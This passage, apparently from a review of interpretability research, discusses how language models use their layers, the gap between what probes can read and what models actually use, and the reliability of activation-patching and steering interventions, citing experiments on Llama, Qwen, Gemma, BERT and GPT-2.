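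The drop in influence on later tokens also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and in Qwen 3 8B and 14B, although it was less pronounced in the Qwen models. In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers seemed to work independently. Information from earlier tokens began to combine only around layer 40, and a single layer collected most of it. The model's last layers still had little effect on later tokens.

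### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solves a problem in steps, each step depends on the result of the one before, so later steps should take place in higher layers. To calculate (3 + 5) × 2 this way, a model would need the 2 in a higher layer than the 3 and the 5.

Csordás and colleagues used residual erasure to measure how long a model goes on using each token. They replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer with an average over many GSM8K tokens, measured the largest change in the probabilities at the answer tokens, and repeated this at every layer. In an arithmetic question given to Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all the numbers remained important until about the middle of the model and then stopped mattering together. The pattern was less clear for a question that required combining two facts.

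This test can miss steps that happen at the last token. Llama 3 8B moves the numbers in a sum to the last position about halfway through its layers, and erasing the original tokens after that has no effect, even if the calculation continues at the last position. Late layers depend only weakly on each other, which makes a long chain of steps there unlikely, but not a short one.

For a broader test, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

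depth score = Σ (l × eₗ) / Σ eₗ

The score is the average layer number, weighted by eₗ, the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. If four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1)/10 = 2. If the effects are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 30/10 = 3. The score did not rise with the difficulty of problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, or with the number of facts to be combined in MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions. Each level had 20 examples.

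The score measures only effects on later tokens, so it can't detect extra computation that late layers do for the current prediction. Because the score is an average, it also stays the same if a harder problem makes early and late layers more important to the same degree.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion with Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models used more layers effectively, but the proportion of effective layers stayed about the same. It did not increase on harder tasks, or in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They suggest that those models reason better because they write more text, rather than because they do more computation per token. Once a model has written an intermediate result, it can use that result from the first layer onwards when processing the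 next token, so it doesn't need extra depth to build on it.

Training can alter this, according to *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), which fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on a reasoning task about relationships. Models trained with fewer constraints reached plausible answers in earlier layers on easier problems, and they also used more layers to combine information. Models whose training had to preserve general language ability did not reach plausible answers earlier on easier problems.

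### Comparing a shallow model with a deep one

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a deeper model performs new kinds of computation or spreads the same ones over more layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best; for example, a layer halfway up the small model best predicted one halfway up the large model. They interpret the larger model as a stretched version of the smaller one.

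The maps are weaker evidence than the skipping experiments because they show only that information at two points is related, not that the models compute it the same way. Any new computation in the larger model could lie in the part that the maps don't predict. The result also comes from a single pair of models.

Across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models scored higher on benchmarks, even after accounting for width. This can happen even if layers do similar work, because each one can still correct a little of the remaining error. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also concludes that most layers in language models don't build successively more abstract representations, and relates this to how loss falls as models become deeper.

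### Two meanings of "important"

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* that importance can rise or fall with depth, depending on what is measured. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into many features, and studied the features tied to a single word and its variants, such as one in GPT-2 small that responds to "sovereign", "sovereignty" and "sovereigns".

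To delete a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream wherever it was active:

new activation = old activation − (feature's strength × feature's direction)

They then measured how much the deletion changed the logit of the feature's own word at those positions and how much it disturbed the logit lens predictions at later layers. The table compares the first and last quarters of the layers in two models, each with two types of autoencoder.

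| Model and autoencoder | Change in own logit, early layers | Change in own logit, late layers | Late damage relative to early | Early downstream disruption relative to late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 30 times | 16 times |
| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 13 times | 7 times |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 3 times | 7 times |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 4 times | 4 times |

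Deleting a late feature damages the word's own score more than deleting an early one does, but it disrupts the following layers less. The damage to the score was 13 to 30 times as large in late layers as in early ones in Gemma 2 2B, but only three to four times as large in Gemma 3 1B. Cho and colleagues use only the Gemma 2 2B range when they summarise this difference.

An activation can be important because the current output depends on it directly, or because later computation builds on it. A researcher could reasonably pick late layers when ranking them by damage to the output, but would pick early ones when ranking them by influence on later layers.

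Both trends partly follow from a layer's position. After a late feature, few layers remain to transform its signal or compensate for its loss. Removing an early feature can disturb more layers. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has on average about 22 layers after it, and a layer in the last quarter has about three. If a deletion disturbed every later layer equally, the total disturbance would be about seven times as large for the early layers from position alone.

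The downstream results also depend on the autoencoder. With GemmaScope and BatchTopK, deleting features at 92% to 100% of the starting layers detectably affected at least one later layer. With LlamaScope, a set of autoencoders for Llama models, the figure was only 31% to 34%. Different autoencoders also gave different effects on the same Gemma models, so differences between the models can't be the only reason for the gap.

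Activation size is no substitute for either measurement. *When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations in Qwen2.5-Math-7B are largest in layers 20 to 28, but that adding noise damaged the model's maths answers most around layers 6 to 9. The noise test used only 50 problems, and its figures are inconsistent. The paper gives layer 6 an importance of 0.34 but layers 6 to 9 an average of 0.011, and it reports negative values, which its formula can't produce. The mismatch between size and effect is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

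### Training, architecture or the measure

The choice of measure largely determines whether late layers look unimportant, but their weak effect on later tokens is not limited to Llama or to ordinary text.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 26 protein language models from seven families. These models process amino acid sequences, and many predict hidden tokens from the context on both sides instead of predicting the next token. For such models, the researchers hid 15% of the tokens, skipped a layer at some positions, and measured the effect on hidden tokens elsewhere. Late layers generally had little influence on other positions, and in most families this pattern was clearer in larger models. The pattern therefore can't be caused by next-token prediction alone.

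Two models were partial exceptions. In ESM3, which also processes protein structure, the weakest effects were mostly in the earliest layers. In ProGen3, a mixture-of-experts model, the pattern did not strengthen with size.

The evidence that early layers have the most influence is less consistent. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same formula while models wrote solutions to GSM8K problems. They studied Qwen3-8B in most detail and found similar patterns in four other models. Skipping middle layers, rather than the first ones, caused the largest disturbances. The same happened when they skipped a layer only while the model processed the question and then let it write the answer normally. Like Csordás and colleagues, they used only 10 problems. In all their models that process sequences in both directions, Siji and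 colleagues also found a group of early layers with little effect on other positions.

The architecture requires influence on later tokens to reach zero at the last layer, but training affects how soon it falls. The clearest evidence comes from Kapl and colleagues, who trained models of the same design in different ways. An ordinary model had all 24 layers from the start. Two others, trained with methods called MIDAS and LIDAS, began with four layers and grew as the researchers repeatedly copied four layers from the middle and inserted the copies there. The two methods differ in exactly which layers they copy.

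On a reasoning task, the ordinary model's intermediate predictions reached their final accuracy by layer 18, while accuracy in the grown models kept rising until the last layer. Skipping late layers also harmed the grown models more, and their depth scores were higher. The architecture therefore doesn't prevent late layers from contributing more than they do after ordinary training.

Kapl and colleagues also tested LN-Scaling, which was designed to make deep layers more useful by reducing the growth of the residual stream there. The table shows the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models. Lower loss is better, and the last two columns give accuracy in per cent.

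| Training method | Depth score relative to ordinary | Loss on new text | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | — | 1.96 | 13.75 | 34.84 |
| LN-Scaling | Lower | 1.97 | 11.00 | 44.38 |
| MIDAS | Higher | 1.97 | 16.07 | 40.88 |
| LIDAS | Higher | 1.96 | 18.59 | 47.34 |

LN-Scaling lowered the depth score, which suggests that the stream's growth is not the main reason late layers have little influence. It still improved accuracy on the simple reasoning tasks, more than MIDAS did. Greater use of late layers may therefore help with reasoning, but reasoning can also improve without it, and greater use made almost no difference to the models' overall loss.

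What a model learns to predict may also affect how many layers it uses. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, some to predict both questions and answers and others to predict only answers. The answer-only models used more of their layers, perhaps because they didn't use capacity to guess unpredictable questions. All the models trained from scratch used later layers for later steps in a calculation, unlike the pretrained Llama models, although this comparison rests on four examples inspected by hand. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic for 10,000 steps raised its average measures of depth, but in individual examples the change was mostly in the last one or two tokens before the answer.

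## Information that can be read from a layer but is not used

Skipping a layer shows how much its output matters, but not what information the layer contains. Researchers train probes on the layer's activations to find that out. Probes can't show whether later layers use the information, so several studies from 2026 pair them with interventions. These studies often find information that is easy to read but seems to have no effect on the model's output.

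### Training and checking a probe

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight language models text descriptions of technical drawings, with coordinates for each line and circle. They then trained probes to tell how two shapes were related, choosing from eight answers such as "parallel" and "tangent". At each of eight depths, they averaged the activations over the tokens describing each shape and joined the two averages into one vector, x. For every possible answer c, the probe computes

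score(c) = w_c · x + b_c

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights w and b on three-quarters of the drawings, and the remaining quarter serves as the test. Plotting the test score against depth shows where the information is readable. On a scale where guessing earns about 0.125 and perfection 1, the best layer in each model scored between 0.678 and 0.720.

A high probe score may reflect the probe or the input rather than anything the model has learned. One control is to train the same probe on shuffled labels, which here lowered the score by more than 0.55. Another is to probe copies of the model with random weights. These scored 0.475 to 0.546, so pretraining had made the relations easier to read. But when Liang and colleagues probed for whether a whole drawing had too few, enough or too many constraints, random models scored 0.676 to 0.690 and trained ones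 only 0.718 to 0.739, so most of that information was available without training the model.

Even a probe that passes both controls doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe is trained on labels supplied by the researcher, and later layers may get the information from a different direction in the activations or not use it at all.

### Amnesic probing

If a model uses a property, removing it from the activations should harm the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. A probe for a yes-or-no property has one weight vector, which points in the direction that best separates the two classes. Let w be that vector, scaled to length 1. Projecting it out of an activation h gives

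h′ = h − (h · w)w

For example, if h = (4, 2) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then h · w = 4 and h′ = (4, 2) − (2.4, 3.2) = (1.6, −1.2). Since h′ has no component along w, the original probe can no longer separate the classes.

A new probe may still find the property along another direction after the first probe's directions are projected out. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeatedly trained a new probe on the altered activations and projected out its directions, until a linear probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

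The test was applied to the last layer of BERT, just before it predicts words. BERT normally identified about 94% of the words correctly. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
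| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Part of speech and the start of a phrase are both easy to read from BERT's vectors, but only the removal of part of speech did much damage. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing them took out 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, and removing as many at random was nearly as harmful.

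Elazar and colleagues also checked whether removing a property had removed other information. They gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had removed other information too.

The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last step of the computation. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. BERT could also see the word it was predicting in these tests. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy slightly, by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

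### Nesting depth in bracket sequences

It is hard to know which information a model needs in ordinary text. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, chose a task where this is clear. Their models predict the next symbol in strings such as ([{}]), where brackets must close in the reverse of the order they opened. Nesting depth is the number of brackets still open, which is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 after each symbol in this string. To close a bracket correctly, a model needs the type of the most recent bracket still open, called the top of the stack, but not the nesting depth.

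The transformers have two layers with one attention head each. The main models learned strings with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. They closed brackets correctly at least 98.2% of the time when the opening bracket was 10 or more positions back.

A probe on the final residual stream predicted nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation fell to 0.18 on strings much longer than those in training and to 0.38 on more deeply nested ones, although the models still solved the task. Removing the depth directions did not change accuracy in four harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types and 18 levels. Sharma and colleagues also removed two directions that encode the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. This did not lower accuracy, while removing two random directions lowered it by 0.197 on average.

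At a closing bracket, the second layer's head gave at least 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket, which is the top of the stack. This connection was essential, since blocking it lowered accuracy by 0.967, while blocking a random connection lowered it by only 0.014.

But Sharma and colleagues conclude that the readable directions help to compute the attention that the task depends on. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier ones. When they removed the probes' directions from the second layer's queries and keys, attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78 to 0.89. However, they report no random control for this test. Removing eight random directions from the residual stream had lowered accuracy by 0.485, so part of the drop in attention may not be specific to the probes' directions.

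The two results can both be right because they concern different points in the computation. The probes read the final residual stream, after attention has finished. Removing directions there can affect only the output step, so it can't show whether attention depended on them.

Another of their results casts doubt on the removal method. A probe identified the type of bracket at the top of the stack with 100% accuracy, yet removing the probe's direction from the residual stream did much less damage than blocking the attention connection. The model needs the bracket type in the final stream to produce the right answer, so if the researchers removed the direction there, as they did for depth, much of the information must have survived. The same method could therefore miss a real dependence on depth, although the model doesn't need depth for this task.

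The attention result also held in a simple language task, where models of the same design had to match a verb to its subject. Blocking the second layer's connection between verb and subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four trained models. The fourth had learned to use the first layer as well, and failed only when the researchers blocked the connection in both layers.

### Probing and steering during training

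Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked whether a direction readable early in training later comes to control the output. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points between steps 1,000 and 143,000 of training. The four groups of tasks test abilities such as ignoring distracting cues or overriding prior expectations.

Xun scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes scored at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 onward. The models' own answers reflected the information much later. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909 during training and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

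The steering test adds the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the residual stream at one layer. It measures how much the right answer's logit rises relative to the highest other logit, and compares this with the effect of random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random average. Steering did harm in four of the other five, all in the first 2,000 steps. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 results would be expected to fall outside two standard deviations by chance, so the single positive result is weak evidence that steering helps.

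The null results are consistent, but the pushes may have been too weak to provide a strong test. The largest effect was only 0.016 logits, while random directions typically moved the score by about 0.03 in the two largest models. Xun replies that stronger pushes within the tested range made no difference. Zahedi and colleagues controlled the output of Gemma 3 4B with pushes equal in length to the activation itself, but they used the direction tied to the output word rather than one found by a probe.

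Xun also argues that models use the readable signal less as training proceeds, because its size along the probe's direction grew by up to 57 times while the steering effect stayed below 0.11% of that size. This ratio is weak evidence because it divides a change in logits by the size of the existing signal, so it falls when the signal grows even if the effect of steering stays the same.

The results for the preregistered hypotheses were indeterminate. Xun had predicted a systematic relationship between model size and the onset of control, but the estimated slope was 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.87. A second test, of change over training, was conclusive in only three of six models, short of a majority. A replication in two OLMo-2 models found the same pattern with smaller effects and was classed as "weak" under a rule fixed in advance. The results clearly show early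 readability but do not show that lasting control followed, although according to the study's subtitle representations become readable "before they become causal".

### Truth, geometry and tone of voice

A probe's direction can affect the output even if most of the features that resemble it do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth direction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature.

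Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18%, so the model depended on that direction.

Alignment was a poor guide partly because it doesn't measure how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 contributes only 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 contributes 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, removing the 16 features they selected changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most closely aligned. Removal mostly changed "True" to "False" without making the model more honest, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

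The results for the technical drawings were more discouraging. The probes scored about 0.7, but the models' own answers scored only 0.028 to 0.344 on the same pairs of shapes. Mistral 7B answered "Coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for this kind of answer bias raised the scores only to between 0.142 and 0.380. Steering from "no constraint" towards "parallel" changed at most 7% of the answers to "parallel", which was no better than steering in random directions.

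Liang and colleagues also added noise to one shape's description and restored its clean activations one layer at a time. Restoring them at layer 4 brought back the probe's original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases. This shows that the activations affect what the probe reads later, but the test did not measure whether they affect the model's answer.

Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 examples raised the scores of their answers from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. Classifiers trained on the same number of examples, but given only the drawings' numbers, reached at most 0.484. The models' activations therefore contained something useful for the task. But fine-tuning can change the activations as well as how later layers use them, so the improvement doesn't prove that the answer was already in the original models' activations but missing from their output.

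*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) found that tone of voice only weakly influenced the answers of four audio-language models. The recordings contained the same or nearly the same words, spoken as a question or a statement, or with different emotions. The researchers measured how much a model used the tone by comparing its answers to the audio with its answers to a bare transcript and to a transcript that described the tone. On questions and statements, the audio improved three models' answers over the bare transcript by 30% to 36% as much as the written description did. The fourth model, DeSTA2.5, answered "statement" every time, although a probe could separate the two kinds of recording perfectly.

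Peng and Nuchged then changed the final token's activation in the layer where the tone was most readable, by adding the difference between the average activations for the two tones. This shifted the answer in the expected direction in all 18 combinations of model and contrast that they tested. In one, the share of angry recordings that Qwen2.5-Omni recognised rose from 37% to 100%. Large changes also made models mislabel some recordings with the opposite tone, so the method biased the answer rather than restoring the model's ability to tell the tones apart.

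The researchers conclude that the models underuse the information. This fits the evidence better than saying the models don't use it, but the interventions are less conclusive than they look. The researchers chose the layer by using the logit lens to look for the words that name each tone. Intervening in such a late layer may directly raise the score of "angry", whether or not the unmodified model relies on the tone.

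### Where information is readable and where interventions work

The layer where information is easiest to read is often not the one where an intervention has the most effect. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) fine-tuned three models to track nesting depth in bracket sequences, then removed the direction a probe used to read that depth at each layer. Two of the models are Pythia transformers, and the third is Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention.

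| Model | Number of layers | Most readable layer | Layer where removal did most damage | Loss of accuracy there (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 11 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 22 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba 130M | 24 | 23 | 19 | 46.3 |

In the Mamba layer where the information was easiest to read, removing it lowered the score by only 0.67 points. This gap between readability and effect is unsurprising if the last layers preserve information that earlier layers have already used.

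Probes can work best at an earlier layer than steering does, or at the same layer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compares three models that process text, images and sound. Steering worked best between 48% and 74% of the way through each model, while probes worked best at 29%, 81% and 100%. In Chameleon-7B, which processes text and images, probes and steering worked best at the same layer (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, 2026).

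The exact layer at which a probe peaks may mean little. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the AUROC for each model and concept varied by at most 0.04 between layers from three-eighths of the depth upward. With differences this small, random variation can determine which layer scores highest. In one of Jiang's small Mamba models, the most readable layer was layer 2 in some training runs and layer 3 in others. Removing the probe's direction reduced the above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14% at one of these layers and did not reduce it at the other.

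Token position matters too: in the calendar experiments, steering at an input word stopped working in the upper layers.

### When a null result shows that information is incidental

If removing a probe's direction doesn't change a model's behaviour, that direction is a poor way to control the behaviour, but the model may still use the information the probe reads. Jiang gives a simple example in which an activation stores the same value y twice, as h = (y, y). The probe reads the first copy and the model uses the second. Removing the first copy leaves (0, y), so the model's behaviour doesn't change, even though it depends completely on y.

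Jiang tested whether copies of y survived by training a new probe after each removal. In 58 of 60 small models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. This undermines conclusions drawn from large effects as well as from null results. If the model had used the first copy, removing it would have made the model fail the task even though a probe could still read y.

Removing more directions reversed many of the conclusions that information was unused. The small models learned three tasks, including parity, where the model outputs whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. On parity and one other task, the models lost 0% to 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy when a single direction was removed. With iterative nullspace projection, which removed up to 100 directions, they lost 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model type. Removing the same number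 of random directions caused a loss of at most 3.9%.

Jiang's models also used nesting depth. In the small transformer, removing 32 directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 83%, compared with 4% for random directions. This is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' result, because Jiang trained the models to report the depth, while Sharma and colleagues' models only had to choose the next bracket.

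A researcher can also estimate the direction badly. Zhang and colleagues looked for a direction that separates images from text, and tested whether models use it to solve spatial problems written in words. In Chameleon-30B, a direction estimated without real images had no effect in any of 19 tests. When they estimated it again by running real images through the model, removing it lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 33.2 percentage points more than on a logic task. Similarly, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that removing probe directions had about as much effect as removing random ones, while changing the whole activation had a much stronger effect.

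Even a good direction may need intervention at more than one layer. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at a single layer faded within a few layers and left the output unchanged, but steering over a range of layers affected the output. Removing a direction at one layer can also fail, because later layers can write the information back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore removes a direction at all 80 layers of a model. In one test, this reduced the number of responses showing a behaviour the paper calls "derailing" from 21 to 9 out of 50. In another, the number fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but not the behaviour.

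Before calling information incidental, researchers must first show that they have removed it. New probes, including nonlinear ones, should fail to recover it at the altered layer and every later one, and the removal should cover all token positions from which the model could recover it. The model's behaviour should then stay the same, within a margin fixed in advance, on inputs where using the information would make a difference. The same procedure should impair behaviour when applied to information the model is known to need, which would show that the test can detect a dependence. Researchers should also repeat the removal with likely backup components disabled, since these could otherwise compensate for the loss.

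No study described here meets all these conditions, and the first may not be achievable yet. Jiang points out that blocking one kind of nonlinear probe doesn't reliably block another. One of Jiang's four small Mamba models trained on parity comes closest. After 23 directions were removed from its last layer, a new linear probe reached only 51.4% accuracy (chance is 50%), and the model still solved the task. Other Mamba models trained in the same way lost much of their accuracy after this kind of removal, so the result applies only to that trained model, that layer and linearly readable information.

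## How reliable the intervention methods are

A direction can look unused because researchers failed to remove the information it carries. A direction that the model doesn't use can also appear to matter, because an intervention can change the output through a route that the intact model never uses. This second error is most likely when researchers patch only part of an activation and choose that part by training.

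### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Ordinary activation patching copies a whole vector from one run into another. Subspace patching copies only the part that lies along a chosen direction. Let v be a vector of length 1 in that direction, a the activation in the run that the researcher changes, and b the activation from the other run. The patched activation is

a′ = a + (b · v − a · v)v

The patch changes the activation only along the direction v. Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the patch changes the output as intended.

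*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction the model doesn't use. Its toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first value has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 in normal use but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries x to the output.

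Suppose a researcher patches from the input 5 into the input 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves h₃ unchanged. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works as if v carried the input, but it does so by taking the difference between the inputs from h₁, where it has no effect, and writing part of it into h₂, where it changes the output.

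Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. In this task, the S-inhibition heads signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers read that signal. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task. The researchers used DAS to find one direction inside this block and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both on new names and sentences.

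They also repeated each patch without the disconnected part of its direction, which can't affect the output. This part is easy to calculate inside the MLP block. The block has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the outputs. In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from every later component, so they instead removed the part that has no effect on the three name movers' queries.

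| Patched activation | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

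A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but very little of the residual-stream direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, even though that activation included the direction that seemed to control the answer.

The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing doesn't predict where ROME edits work. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME edits by changing the MLP activation along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001, so an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway.

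### The dispute over the word "illusion"

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the test also rejects good directions. In the toy network, h₃ carries the input, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass. But part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), is disconnected, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

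This counterexample depends on the length of the remainder, which Makelov and colleagues rescale to 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues write that this would make the loss larger, but the output is then exactly 5, so nothing is lost. The misleading direction also gives 5 when its remainder is rescaled, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction and both remainders point along it. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2's MLP block, where the output depends on 768 directions.

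Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that even a good direction may have a disconnected part, because the activations that ordinary inputs produce usually vary along some directions that have no later effect. In their view, the results reflect the network's geometry, and calling them illusions is a mistake.

They also criticise the measure, logit difference, because it can fall by about half when a patch lowers the probability of the right name only from 0.505 to 0.5025, which leaves the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a circuit often has several components contributing to one signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The objection to the factual recall experiments is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in those experiments on a single pair of facts and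 tested it on the same pair, so it might only force that one answer.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching the residual stream flipped 70% of the answers and patching the MLP block flipped 4%. They therefore agree with Makelov and colleagues about the main measurements, but disagree about what the MLP direction means. Makelov and colleagues accept that the block could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but consider this unlikely. Their best evidence is that they found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. If such a direction exists whatever the weights are, finding one is no evidence that the trained model uses it.

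Comparing the effect of a subspace patch with that of a whole-activation patch can't show whether the subspace patch follows the direction that the model uses. In the MLP block, patching one direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole vector, which should make a researcher suspicious. But *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider sound, also had a larger effect than patching the whole vector. In the toy network, patching the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole vector.

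*Parasite Features* (2026) describes a similar false match in which the readable direction encodes a real feature that the model uses elsewhere, but not for the task under study. A patch can link that feature to another direction that steers the output. Removing the part of the patch that has no effect anywhere in the model would miss this case.

### Activations outside the natural range

The dormant pathway is one example of how interventions can put a model into states that no input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when every number in the patched activation comes from a real run.

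Suppose that the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius r. Measured from the centre, one activation is at (u₁, u₂) and another at (v₁, v₂). A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (u₁, v₂). This point lies outside the circle whenever

u₁² + v₂² > r²

For example, if r is 5, the points (4, 1) and (1, 4) are both about 4.1 from the centre, inside the circle. The patched point (4, 4) is about 5.7 from the centre, outside it. In the worst case, combining (5, 0) with (0, 5) gives a point r√2, or about 7.1, from the centre.

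Grant and colleagues prove that, given enough pairs, the same happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Copying a whole vector avoids the problem within that vector, but it combines the vector with activations from another prompt, and that combination may be just as unnatural.

Grant and colleagues also examined three methods in real models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and a version of DAS. All three shifted activations away from their natural distribution. Some shifts are harmless, so Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are invalid.

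Whether a shift in activations is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A shift that the layer's weights cancel doesn't undermine a claim about the layer's total output, but it may still change what individual weights contribute to that output. A shift can also be harmless if the model responds only to whether a value is positive or negative. For example, replacing 3 with 0.5 can't change such a model's answer, even if it creates a combination of values that never occurs naturally.

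The misleading cases are those in which the shift activates something that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues give an example with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the three add up to more than zero. The two natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. The two natural activations for B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate no units.

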